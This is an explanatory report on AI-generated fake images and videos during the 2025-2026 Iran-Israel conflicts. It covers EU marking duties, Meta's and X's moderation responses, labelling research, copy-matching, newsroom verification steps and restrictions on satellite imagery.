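These calculations rest on a test of still images, and video may be easier or harder. GPT-5-mini is now an old model, and newer ones probably do better. On the other hand, Chrysidis and colleagues could include only fakes that somebody had noticed and written about. Their classification was also imperfect, so some of the programs' apparent errors may be mistakes in the classification.

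Like the research, the test material concentrates on faces. Of the 13 widely cited collections that Raza examined, ten contain faked faces or talking heads of public figures, and the other three cover audio or audio combined with video. None focuses on scenes such as a burning hospital.

### Europe's marking duty

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that offer generators to put machine-readable marks on their output, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*. People or organisations that use AI professionally must also give viewers a visible or audible notice when realistic AI images, audio or video could pass for genuine, rather than relying on a hidden watermark.

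These rules have applied since 2 August 2026. Generators already on the market had until 2 December to start marking their output, and that deadline has now passed (Jarovsky, 2026, *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*). Companies that break the marking rule risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The rule also covers companies outside the EU if people use their system's output in the EU.

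Rijsbosch and colleagues ran their upload test ten weeks before the December deadline, so more tools may carry marks now. The EU's voluntary code of practice calls for several layers of marking, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). But common technical standards for marking and detection are still in preparation, according to 凤凰网's *欧盟AI法案内容标记义务12月2日生效，未标记最高罚全球营收3%* (2026), a Chinese news report from the day of the deadline. Poland's enforcement office, the first of its kind in the EU, opened only on 28 October, according to the same report.

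The law counts people who regularly earn money from posting crisis fakes on social media as professionals and requires them to disclose the fakes, but people who make and post them in a personal capacity have no such duty. The rule therefore covers engagement farmers, whom a European regulator may never be able to identify, and exempts an unpaid partisan who posts the same video under his own name.

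AI-enhanced pictures are another borderline case for compulsory marking. Standard editing is exempt, and Rijsbosch and colleagues list rescaling and minor technical corrections as examples. Inserting an object goes beyond that. The user who sharpened the picture of Alex Pretti may have wanted only standard editing, but the software produced what looked like a gun.

Wider marking could also mislead people about pictures that have no label. *Unspectacular Feed* (LeeYouk, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI labels made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with generated images, but more receptive to false claims illustrated with human-made pictures and more sceptical of true claims with a labelled image. Much of the false material in a war is old footage with a new caption, which even an honest and complete labelling system would leave unlabelled.

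## What can platforms do in the first hours?

Platforms can act against a fake that carries no mark, because they have information that viewers and fact-checkers lack. A platform can see where an account logs in, which other accounts the same person runs, how fast a post is spreading and whether the platform's own software is recommending the post to strangers. In June 2025 Facebook had nearly all of this information about one fake war video but did not use it.

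### The Haifa video

On 15 June 2025, two days after Israel began bombing Iran, a Facebook page posted a video of ruined buildings and smoke, with the text "Live now – Haifa Towards Down". The page called itself a news source and had 161,000 followers, but the person posting was in the Philippines. AFP's fact-checkers identified a very similar video, apparently first posted on TikTok, as AI-generated. The Facebook post drew more than 700,000 views.

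The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, ruled on the post on 10 March 2026. The Oversight Board's decision on the Haifa video describes four points at which Meta could have acted:

1. Six users reported the post nine times in total. Meta's automated systems gave the reports no priority, so no reviewer looked at them.
2. A program that looks for misinformation sent the post to outside fact-checkers on the day it appeared. They never reached it, because Meta sends them more posts than they can check.
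3. Meta could automatically label AI-generated still images that carried recognisable metadata, but not video. For video it relied on uploaders to disclose their use of AI.
4. Meta had activated its crisis protocol for both countries, which lets it assign extra resources. Its automated moderation kept the same models and thresholds as before.

Meta's software had therefore flagged the post within a day, and the failure came afterwards. The users' reports may not have helped a reviewer much, since the user who later appealed to the Board complained of "terrorism acts" and did not clearly show that they knew the video was fake.

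Meta defended leaving the video up. According to Meta's *AI Generated Video in Iran-Israel conflict* (2025), its rules require removal only when misinformation is likely to contribute directly to imminent physical harm, and none of its partner organisations had warned of such a risk. Meta also has a "High Risk AI" label for realistic fakes that could seriously deceive the public on an important matter. Only its in-house policy teams can apply that label, and nobody had sent them the post. They examined it after the Board took up the case in November 2025 and decided too much time had passed for a label to matter.

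The Board agreed that Meta did not have to remove the video, but ruled that Meta should have applied the High Risk AI label. It rejected the idea that partners' silence showed there was no danger, partly because many partners had told the Board that Meta was responding to them less.

By then the post was gone and could not be labelled. After the Board asked who was behind the page, Meta had investigated and disabled three administrators' accounts. One had misrepresented its owner's identity, one belonged to the owner of an account Meta had already disabled, and one had artificially inflated engagement. Disabling them also removed the page, which had been eligible for Stars, a scheme that lets viewers tip creators.

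Meta thus found grounds to close the page without deciding whether the video was real. It could have run the same investigation in June, when the post was spreading. The Board found other versions of the video on Meta's platforms weeks after the post, and none had a label.

### Meta's reply

The Board's rulings bind Meta only on the post in question, and Meta can reject its policy recommendations, as WITNESS notes. Meta replied to the seven recommendations on 8 May 2026, according to *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content* by Khaled Mansour. Mansour is the Board's co-chair, so this is one side's account of the reply.

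| What the Board asked Meta to do | Meta's reply |
|---|---|
| Write a separate set of rules for AI-generated content | Declined |
| Look for dangerous false claims in a crisis without waiting for partners | Already does this, according to Meta |
| Show users provenance records wherever they exist | Partly implemented |
| Invest in better detection of AI images, audio and video | Partly implemented |
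| Add provenance records and hidden watermarks to the output of its own AI tools | Partly implemented |
| Apply the High Risk labels much more often | Assessing whether it is feasible |
| Publish the penalties for not disclosing AI | Assessing whether it is feasible |

Of the Board's requests, using High Risk labels more often would have made the most difference to the Haifa post, but Meta has not committed to it. Mansour writes that some earlier recommendations have been under assessment for more than two years. Still, Meta has at least partly implemented 75% of the Board's recommendations since 2021.

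In an upload test that Rijsbosch and colleagues ran in September 2026, Instagram labelled 14 of 17 files. At least five of those 14 must have been videos, which suggests some progress, since Meta apparently now labels some video automatically. But the one image they made with Meta AI had only ordinary metadata, with no provenance record or hidden watermark.

On 17 September the Board ruled on another deepfake, which showed a Scottish councillor making a hateful remark about refugees. The councillor had reported it herself, but no human reviewed the post, according to the Oversight Board's *AI Video Faking UK Politician’s Immigration Views*. The video dated from November 2025, so the case is weak evidence of how Meta handles such reports now. The Board's criticism of the rules themselves was current, and Bell (2026) reported it in *Oversight Board says Meta's rules for AI deepfakes are 'consistently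 and fundamentally inadequate'*.

### X's payment rule

On 3 March 2026, the fourth day of the Iran war, Nikita Bier announced that X users who posted AI-generated videos of an armed conflict without disclosing the use of AI would lose their revenue share for 90 days, and permanently after a second offence. X left the videos up. This was its first rule requiring anyone to disclose AI, according to Engadget's *X to require AI labels on armed conflict videos from paid creators*.

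The rule covers only videos, not fake satellite pictures or other stills. It also leaves out disasters, shootings and everyone who is not in the payment scheme. The announcement did not cover a video game clip that Gizmodo pointed to, which was captioned "An Iranian plane VS a US ship" and had over seven million views.

X finds violations through Community Notes and through metadata or other signs of an AI tool, according to the announcement quoted by 404 Media. Notes usually arrive late, and they can be wrong. One note labeled the genuine video of Netanyahu with the "vanishing" ring as fake, so a paid user who had posted it could have come under suspicion.

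There is little evidence that the rule worked. About a week after the announcement, Joe Bodnar of ISD said that the feeds he monitored were "still flooded" with AI content about the war, according to The News International. He cited a paying account's AI clip that had drawn more views than Bier's announcement. This is only his impression, and nobody seems to have published a count from before and after the rule. X did not reply when AFP asked how many accounts it had stopped paying. The two networks that ISD studied drew their billion views in the first month of the war, nearly all of which came after the announcement, though many of their posts were not AI videos.

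The penalty may still matter to people who depend on the income. At the rates some creators have reported, 90 days without payment would have cost an average account in the BRICS4CLICKS network between $2,500 and $7,000. But researchers told AFP that many users who post AI fakes are not in the scheme, according to Daily Sabah's *AI fakes of Middle East war flood X feeds despite new policy*.

X kept the rule when it replaced revenue sharing in September. Allegra Jacchia, X's head of creators, said the old scheme's incentives had become "misaligned" because some users were earning money from other people's work (Pavithran, *New rules revealed*). X says the new scheme also bars government accounts. On paper, its ban on paying for copied and misleading posts covers much of the old footage shared with false captions. But someone who generates a fake missile strike has not copied anything, so X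 still has to notice that it is fake.

### TikTok and YouTube

TikTok and YouTube both require uploaders to disclose realistic AI content, and both label the output of their own AI tools. Since May 2026, YouTube has shown the label directly below long videos and on top of short ones, according to YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators*. A label alone does not change whether YouTube recommends a video or pays for it, so a disclosed fake of a burning city can keep spreading and earning money if it breaks no other rule.

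### What labels do to viewers

Experiments suggest that labels reduce belief in the posts that carry them. LeeYouk describes work by Wittenberg and colleagues, who compared labels identifying content as AI-made with labels warning that it could mislead. Both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts, but the AI label alone barely changed people's willingness to engage with a post, and the warnings did more to discourage sharing. This supports the Board's preference for the High Risk label, which warns of deception, over the routine "AI info" label.

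The routine label is also too common to work as a warning. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content*, Facebook users saw it on more than 360 million items in 29 days of October 2024. Most of those items were presumably harmless.

Labelling some fakes probably makes people trust the unlabelled ones somewhat more. Höltervennhoff and colleagues found that AI labels made people more receptive to false claims with human-made pictures. They did not test unlabelled AI fakes, but viewers would have no way to tell those from the human-made pictures. Platforms had labelled only about a third of the deepfakes that Rijsbosch and colleagues identified, which leaves many that viewers could trust more for this reason.

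People who use AI honestly also have a reason not to disclose it. Schilke and Reimann ran 13 experiments and found that people trusted someone less after learning that the person had used AI, whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. A creator interviewed by LeeYouk did not disclose using AI to extend magazine pictures, fearing that viewers would assume the whole post was artificial. Disclosure rules therefore put honest users at a disadvantage, and whoever ran the Haifa page would have exposed it by following them.

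### Five levers compared

Platforms can label a post, recommend it less, stop paying its author, investigate the account behind it, or find copies of a known fake.

Matching copies needs some explanation because it could multiply the effect of every fact-check. A simple version has three steps:

1. Shrink a frame to a grid of 8 × 8 grey squares.
2. Write 1 for each square that is brighter than the average and 0 for each that is darker, which gives a code of 64 digits.
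3. Compare two codes digit by digit, and treat the frames as copies if they differ in no more than, say, ten places.

Unlike the hash in a provenance record, this code changes by only a few digits after a small edit, so a slightly blurred or recompressed copy still matches. A strip of text across two of the eight rows could change up to 16 digits, which is enough to prevent a match. The Board suspected a similar problem in Haifa, where added text may have kept AFP's verdict on the TikTok video from reaching the Facebook version. Raising the limit to 16 would catch more edited copies but also match more unrelated pictures, since many bombing scenes have a bright sky above dark rubble.

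X has shown that a platform can detect copied posts on a large scale when money is at stake. In July 2026, it said it had found 1.5 million copied posts in its latest payment cycle, including some with new watermarks or introductions (Сизов, 2026, *X розправляється з творцями, що крадуть контент*). X was sending the copiers' earnings to the original uploaders. If the original were a fake that nobody had yet caught, this policy would send the forger the earnings from its copies.

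| Lever | Speed | Reach | Risk to genuine footage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | Minutes if the file carries a mark; hours or days if a person must decide | One post, unless the platform also matches copies | Viewers may disbelieve a wrongly labelled video, but they can still see it |
| Less recommendation | Minutes, before anyone has checked | Strangers' feeds, but not private messages | High if software decides alone, because the uploader may not notice |
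| Payment rule | Up to two weeks, when X next pays | Only paid accounts; works mainly by deterring the next fake | Low for the footage; an innocent user may lose income |
| Account investigation | Hours to months | Everything the account or network posts | A mistake can delete a witness's whole archive |
| Matching of copies | Minutes, once someone has judged the first copy | Every close copy on that platform | Repeats any mistake in that judgement, and can catch fact-checkers who show the clip |

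Recommending a suspect clip less is the strongest step a platform can take in the first hour, because it can do so while the facts are still unclear and reverse it later. Meta already does this in some cases outside the United States. It lowered the reach of protest footage that someone had paired with chants supporting Rodrigo Duterte, the former Philippine president, while the video waited for fact-checkers. They never reviewed it, according to Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board is fine with leaving manipulated content on Facebook*. But using software to slow every suspected clip could also hold back genuine footage. If only one clip in 20 were fake, a detector as accurate as GPT-5-mini would slow about five genuine clips for every fake one.

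Account information could narrow the choice of what to review. A page presented as live from Haifa but run by someone logging in from the Philippines deserves human review before the platform recommends it to hundreds of thousands of people. The mismatch alone doesn't justify removal, since relatives abroad often post footage for people whose internet has been cut off. The evidence is much stronger if the page is also linked to a disabled account.

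### Can Community Notes work faster?

Brookings gives two reasons why Community Notes may struggle in a crisis. The formula that decides which notes to publish stays the same however urgent the subject, and volunteers may lack the tools or skill to judge an AI video. The share of notes that raters find helpful has also fallen over time. In the most recent data, through January 2026, the median time before anyone wrote a note on an AI video was 11.3 hours.

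X could relax the formula during a declared emergency. If it lowered the minimum helpfulness score from 0.40 to 0.30, a note with average support of about 0.57 could appear after ten ratings instead of about 21. But more mistakes like the one about Netanyahu's ring would also appear. The change would not shorten the wait for a first note, which was longer than the rating stage in the study of health posts.

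AI programs can already write notes on X, and they could shorten that first wait. Like Grok, though, they would struggle with a new picture, because reliable text about it may not exist yet. More notes would also need more raters, and ratings per note were already falling.

A better reform might be to show raters notes from established fact-checking organisations first, then attach each approved note to every copy of the fake, as X has done for matching images since 2023. This would keep the requirement for agreement across viewpoints and use raters' limited time where it is most valuable. It would still depend on raters being awake and interested, which no platform can guarantee for a war far from most of its users.

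In 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States, the only country where it publishes Community Notes. In other countries, a "false" rating from a fact-checker reduces a post's reach, which a Community Note does not do.

### Europe's emergency power

Article 36 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law regulating online platforms, covers crises in which extraordinary circumstances seriously threaten public security or public health in the EU or a significant part of it. The European Board for Digital Services, made up of national regulators, must first recommend action. The European Commission can then require platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess whether they are contributing to the threat, take measures of their choice against it and report back. The requirement lasts up to three months, and the Commission can extend it once by up to three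 more.

The Commission appears never to have used this power. After Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, the Commission relied on the act's ordinary procedures. It first asked X for information, then in December opened a formal investigation into, among other things, whether Community Notes worked. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million over its blue ticks, advertising archive and researchers' access to data, but did not settle the question about Community Notes.

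Article 36 would be too slow for the first hours even if the Commission used it, because regulators have to meet and platforms then need time to respond. A war in Iran also might not count as a threat to public security in Europe, although a terrorist attack on a European city probably would. Article 48 of the act is more promising for a quick response because it lets the Commission encourage platforms to agree on voluntary crisis protocols in advance, with named contacts and staff ready to start work.

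### The free-expression objection

Much false material is lawful, and people have a right to be wrong, to joke and to imagine what a war looks like. The Oversight Board has held that preventing people from being misled is not in itself a legitimate reason to restrict speech. It follows the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in asking whether a restriction has clear rules and a legitimate aim, and whether it is the least intrusive measure that would work. The Board thought the Haifa video unlikely to cause violence, so it considered removal excessive and a label proportionate.

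The objection is strongest when a platform or government might be wrong about what is fake. If platforms had been required to follow Trump's judgement when he denied that Iran's explosive boats existed, they would have suppressed genuine footage.

Some Board members want the platform to recommend posts with a High Risk label less during a war. Users could still publish these posts to their followers, but the restriction would be harsh for a witness in a bombed city who has 50 followers and no other way to reach the world.

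Other critics think imminent physical harm is too narrow a test. A submission to the Oversight Board's public comments portal draws on research in Sudan to argue that the test misses harm that builds up across many posts. Even if no single fake causes an attack, many together can leave people unable to find information they need to stay safe. But almost any false post could contribute to such harm, so this argument sets no obvious limit on which posts platforms should act against.

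The Board disagreed about the Scottish deepfake. The majority ordered its removal as hate speech, but would have given it a High Risk AI label if it had stayed up. One minority thought that label too restrictive and preferred the routine one. Another minority would have removed the video as misinformation, partly because Meta applies so few AI labels in practice.

Platforms can avoid some of these disputes by acting on an account's behaviour. Meta, for example, did not have to decide what happened in Haifa to see that the page's administrators had broken its rules on identity and engagement. But an Iranian dissident may also use a false name and log in through another country, so a rule against deceptive accounts can expose or silence that person too. Reviewers therefore need evidence of deception beyond a hidden identity, such as a false claim to be a news outlet or a group of accounts that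 inflate engagement on one another's posts.

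## What can newsrooms, photo agencies and governments do?

An editor can hold back a clip until someone has checked it, whereas a platform usually judges a post after people have begun to share it. Checkers can work without a watermark or the platform's help, but they need other evidence about the event, such as satellite images, other people's footage and contact with whoever was filming. In the 2026 Iran war, governments and satellite companies withheld some of that evidence.

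### Checking a clip

Many large newsrooms have a verification desk, a team that checks pictures from outside the organisation. During the June 2025 war between Israel and Iran, specialists at the Dutch broadcaster NOS filtered out dozens of pictures that were fake or that they could not authenticate, according to Suriname Times' *AI-nepvideo's volop ingezet in oorlog tussen Israël en Iran*.

Suppose such a desk receives a twelve-second video of a burning hospital. The checker first looks for the earliest upload by running a few frames through a reverse image search and looking for older copies on social media. On the first day of the June 2025 war, for example, Iranian state television showed missiles exploding over the sea. RFE/RL, a broadcaster funded by the US government, traced the footage to an older upload by searching for its thumbnail. If the checker finds an older copy, she can stop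 there. If she finds none, the clip may be new or invented.

She then checks the location by comparing buildings, roads and signs with maps and satellite pictures. After the strike on the school in Minab, journalists from several European broadcasters located the site together. Satellite pictures showed two nearby Revolutionary Guard buildings, which the journalists identified by their Farsi signs, and eyewitness videos helped confirm the area, according to the EBU. Meanwhile, social media users claimed that a genuine picture of the destruction came from a 2021 attack in Kabul, and Grok repeated the claim for hours.

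To fix the time, the checker can use weather records, plants and shadows. The rule for shadows is:

height of object ÷ length of shadow = tangent of the sun's angle above the horizon

In Tehran, a five-metre lamp post casts a shadow of about one metre at midday in late June and about eight metres in early January. A rough measurement of a shadow can therefore rule out the claimed season, as the bare shrubs did in the Evin Prison video.

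The fourth step is to compare the clip with independent footage. When Iran attacked Dubai, real videos showed smoke near the Burj Khalifa, while AI videos showed a rocket hitting it. Real footage of the undamaged tower, filmed after the supposed hit, would show that the rocket videos were fake. The checker has to confirm that the footage comes from different people, because a forger can now generate several consistent views of one invented scene.

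Finally, she contacts the person who filmed it and asks for the original file, the clips recorded just before and after, and a description of what is outside the frame. She should find the person's phone number herself if she can, because a video call can also be faked, as the fraud against Arup showed.

Newsrooms do not generally publish how long each step takes, so the times below are rough estimates for a short clip.

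| Step | Rough time | How well it will survive better generators |
|---|---|---|
| Find the first upload | 5 to 30 minutes | Well for old footage; poorly for a new fake, which may have no earlier copy |
| Match the place | 30 minutes to a day | Less well, because a forger can start from a real photograph |
| Fix the time | 15 minutes to several hours | Moderately; a careful forger can match the season and the weather |
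| Compare independent footage | An hour to several days | Well, if the sources really are separate |
| Contact the person who filmed it | Minutes, or never | Best, because a forger has to keep up the story under questioning |

Looking for misspelled signs and odd hands takes seconds, but this method will be the first to fail as generators improve. The slower checks take more time than a producer has in the first hour, so a desk should try to reach the person who filmed the clip immediately, while the searches are running. If no answer comes in time, the newsroom can follow the advice Alexios Mantzarlis gave the Reuters Institute and publish what is known and unknown without waiting for full verification. It can report that a hospital may have been hit without showing the clip.

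### What changed after SalamPix

The agencies reacted to the SalamPix fakes mainly by blocking the supplier and telling clients to withdraw its pictures. DW and the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* searched older SalamPix pictures and found irregularities.

Lasting changes are harder to find. CEPIC, an association of picture agencies, has advertised a members' webinar on detecting AI images, led by ANP's forensic expert, Alexander Schippers. Some German magazines have asked agencies to sign letters accepting full liability if a fake gets through, according to Kaptur. No agency appears to have announced regular re-checks of suppliers it has already approved, although the fakes came through such suppliers.

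Paul Melcher objects to the liability letters because they leave one company liable and give everyone else less reason to check pictures carefully. He has worked in picture licensing for more than 20 years, so he may be sympathetic to the agencies. But he is probably right about newsrooms, because a magazine that can recover its losses from a supplier has less reason to inspect the pictures itself. The letters could still help if they made agencies re-examine their own suppliers, which a magazine cannot do.

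Agencies are the best place to stop such fakes because a few companies supply many newsrooms. If Abaca Press had refused SalamPix, the German and Dutch newsrooms that published SalamPix's fakes would not have received them through Abaca. Agencies can also undo their mistakes quickly, as ANP did by blocking everything from SalamPix at once.

Agencies receive far too many pictures to examine them all, but they could examine a sample. If ANP checked ten random pictures from each of its 129 partners, at five minutes each, the work would take about 108 hours a month, less than one full-time job.

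Suppose that one in ten of a partner's pictures is fake and that the checker catches nine fakes out of ten. Each sampled picture then has a 9% chance of exposing the partner:

- chance of finding a fake in one month: 1 − 0.91^10 ≈ 61%
- chance within three months: 1 − 0.91^30 ≈ 94%

If only one picture in a hundred were fake, the monthly chance would fall to about 9%. Agencies could do better by sampling mostly pictures from wars and closed countries. Nobody knows what share of SalamPix's stock was fake, but the doubtful Mahabad picture was available for more than three years. Over that time, even a small monthly sample would have had a good chance of exposing the supplier.

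Agencies could also require photographers to say when a picture is not their own. According to Melcher, the French trade uses the term *récup* for a picture obtained from an amateur, a social media account or a government press office. If the pictures from the Revolutionary Guards' platform had carried this label, editors would have known that they came from one side in the war.

### Forensic help for small newsrooms

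A local paper with six journalists cannot employ a forensics specialist, but WITNESS runs the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, which sends suspected fakes to outside experts for quick examination. According to the Carnegie Endowment, the force corroborated the finding that the Evin video was probably AI-generated. WITNESS's *Submission to the Oversight Board* (2025) drew on the force's work during the June 2025 war.

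WITNESS does not appear to have published how many cases the force handles or how long it takes to answer. The response times matter more, because a verdict after two days helps a human rights investigator but is too late for a news editor with a bulletin that evening.

Named experts who explain their methods are also a defence against false forensics. In the 2026 war, people used "heatmaps", which colour the supposedly suspicious parts of an image, to discredit authentic photographs of a 1 March strike on Niloofar Square. Tech Policy Press' *How AI Content Detection is Being Weaponized in the Iran War* explains that a heatmap may be invented, rest on a bad method, or come from a tool that someone told what result they wanted. A small newsroom without expert advice could easily mistake one for proof.

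### Losing the view from above

Satellite pictures matter most where reporters cannot go. BBC Verify used pictures from Planet Labs in its reporting on Minab, and newsrooms combined satellite pictures with video to conclude that an American Tomahawk missile had probably hit the school there. President Trump denied US involvement, but news organisations later reported that a US military investigation had found the United States responsible, according to the Global Investigative Journalism Network's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists' Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026).

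Planet normally released high-resolution pictures within a few hours. In the first days of March it imposed a 96-hour delay, which it extended on 10 March to 14 days for Iran, the Gulf states, nearby allied bases and existing conflict zones (Arana, 2026, *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay*). On 4 April it began indefinitely withholding all pictures taken since 9 March. It told customers that the US government had asked all imagery companies to do so, and that it would release selected pictures for urgent needs or in the public interest (Shakil, 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*). Its competitor Vantor also restricted access but said no government had ordered it to.

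In early July, Planet restored access to pictures of nearly 800 sites in Iran. The BBC could then see damage to military sites around Bushehr and Isfahan that had occurred since 9 March. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) reported on 29 November that Planet had only partly restored access to its Middle East imagery.

The European Union also delayed satellite pictures. It normally puts free pictures from its Copernicus satellites online within hours, but in late October the investigative group Bellingcat found that those of Gaza City, the Israeli coast and part of the West Bank had been appearing more than 24 hours late since March. The Commission then admitted to "restrictive measures" to protect European interests but would not say which areas they covered, according to Noovo Info's *L'UE restreint la diffusion de ses images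 satellitaires au Moyen-Orient* (2026).

There is a serious security argument for restricting satellite images. Planet said it wanted to keep adversaries from using its pictures to target allied personnel and civilians. Todd Harrison, a former US Air Force captain now at the American Enterprise Institute, told BBC Verify that Iran had few surveillance satellites of its own. According to Murphy, in *Concerns after satellite provider restricts Iran images following US pressure*, commercial pictures would help Iran choose targets and see whether its strikes had worked. The second use creates a problem for fact-checkers, because a picture that disproves an Iranian claim to have destroyed a radar also shows Iran that it missed.

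Investigators object that the restrictions went much further than this reasoning supports. The restrictions covered Gaza and southern Lebanon as well as American bases. Oxfam had used satellite pictures to check whether water systems in Gaza still worked, because its staff could not reach them. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a nonprofit that works on space policy, thought the restrictions would affect what the American public could learn rather than the battlefield (Gohd, 2026, *It probably will start a precedent*). Early in the war, satellite pictures had shown more damage to American bases than the Trump administration had acknowledged.

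Kevin O'Connell, a former head of the US Office of Space Commerce, doubted that the restrictions worked at all. Chinese and other companies soon offered pictures of the same places, so Iran could probably still buy them. It is also unclear whether the American companies acted freely. Bill Greer, who once worked for Vantor's predecessor, told BBC Verify that when a company's largest customer is also its regulator, "the line between voluntary and involuntary gets very thin."

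A short delay is easier to defend than an indefinite one. Geoawesome, a site about mapping technology, cites Alexander Gunkel, who runs the satellite-analysis company Space4Good, as arguing that operational intelligence may become historical evidence within 24 hours. A ship or convoy will have moved by then, but a ruined school will still be there. The delay protects fixed targets less, because a commander can still act on day-old images showing that a radar survived. The best compromise is probably longer restrictions around bases and a day's delay elsewhere.

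The loss affected some checks more than others. Checkers exposed the fake picture of the base in Bahrain by finding the old Google Earth image it was made from, and old images still help to match a picture to a place. But investigators could no longer establish quickly what had happened. Bellingcat's head of research, Carlos Gonzalez, told GIJN that the delay mainly reduced how certain they could be in the first days. Amir Farhand of the mapping platform Soar.Atlas saw a "massive spike" in fake satellite pictures during the war, though demand for pictures of the damage would have encouraged forgers even without the restrictions.

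Newsrooms turned to European satellites, whose pictures are blurrier. Christoph Koettl of the *New York Times* told BBC Verify that he could not make out cars in them. Bellingcat also published a damage map on 7 April that uses radar instead of cameras, according to MiGFlug's *When Satellites Go Dark, Radar Sees Through* (2026), a company blog. The satellite sends out radio waves and measures the echo from each patch of ground, which usually changes when a building collapses. The method is a statistical test, which in simplified form is:

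t = (change in average echo) ÷ (normal scatter × √(1/passes before + 1/passes after))

If a patch had a normal scatter of 1 unit over 12 passes and its average echo then fell by 3 units over 4 passes, t would be about 5.2, far more than chance would usually produce. The test needs several passes after an attack, so the map improves over weeks and is little use in the first hours. The test also shows only that something changed. Abdel-Ghani (2026) explains in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* that investigators need sharper pictures to tell what a building was and what weapon hit it.

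### What officials can do

Governments can warn people about a fake before it appears. Ukraine did this in March 2022, about two weeks before hackers released a fake video of Zelensky telling soldiers to surrender. Nobody can say how much the warning helped, because the fake was crude and Zelensky answered it quickly. But the warning took little effort and gave soldiers reason to doubt the video before they saw it.

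Advance warnings suit predictable fakes, such as a false surrender or a false evacuation order. They are less useful against invented explosions, since nobody knows beforehand which building a forger will choose. General warnings also make people reject more genuine pictures. A better warning would tell people where a real order would appear, so that they can check whether one is genuine.

Officials can also release authentic footage quickly, before a fake spreads in its absence, as one did after the capture of Nicolás Maduro. Speed is not always enough, as Netanyahu found when doubters rejected one real video after another. His office had also weakened its position by publishing a video with AI-generated Farsi audio. Evidence that others can check works better, so officials can publish full recordings with a time and place and give independent photographers access.

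The easiest measure is for ministers and embassies to stop sharing images and videos that nobody has checked. Google's detector would have identified the schoolbag image that Iran's embassy in Austria posted as AI-generated. The Evin video would have been harder to catch, but Gideon Sa'ar could have asked the air force, which had just bombed the prison, what footage it had before sharing it. The Carnegie Endowment points out that the video showed a clean, precise strike, while the real bombs did significant collateral damage. Sharing it therefore misled people about the harm as well as about whether the footage was real.

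Officials have little incentive to be careful about what they share, because a popular fake can help their cause and a retraction is embarrassing. The people they claim to support may be harmed as a result. *The Real Iranian Women Protesters Trump Made Look Synthetic* (Alimardani, 2026) describes women held in Iranian prisons under threat of execution. People who said they were defending the women shared invented photographs alongside real ones that AI had made look artificial. This made the real evidence easier to doubt. Editors can give officials more reason to be careful by reporting their reposts as claims and naming them when a clip turns out to be false.

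### Shutdowns and press restrictions

Governments also affect how much genuine footage is available. Israel does not let foreign journalists enter Gaza independently, so newsrooms depend on residents' videos and satellite pictures, and the 2026 restrictions removed many of the satellite pictures. The United Arab Emirates strictly limits what people may post. When Iranian missiles and drones hit Dubai, some well-known Germans there said they had deleted material because they were unsure what the rules allowed. According to the EBU, other influencers posted near-identical messages saying the city was safe. Those messages did not help viewers tell real damage from invented damage.

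An internet shutdown disrupts nearly every step of verification. Witnesses cannot upload, so the first copy of a video may appear days later from an account abroad, and fact-checkers cannot call the person who filmed it. WITNESS found that people spreading fakes exploited such blackouts during the June 2025 war.

Factnameh found none of the usual mislabelled old photographs on the first day of the same war, while Tehran's residents were still posting freely, which suggests that openness helps limit such misuse. A government that restricts pictures for security reasons could still keep some genuine footage available by letting accredited photographers film damage and releasing the results after a fixed delay, with the location of sensitive sites removed.
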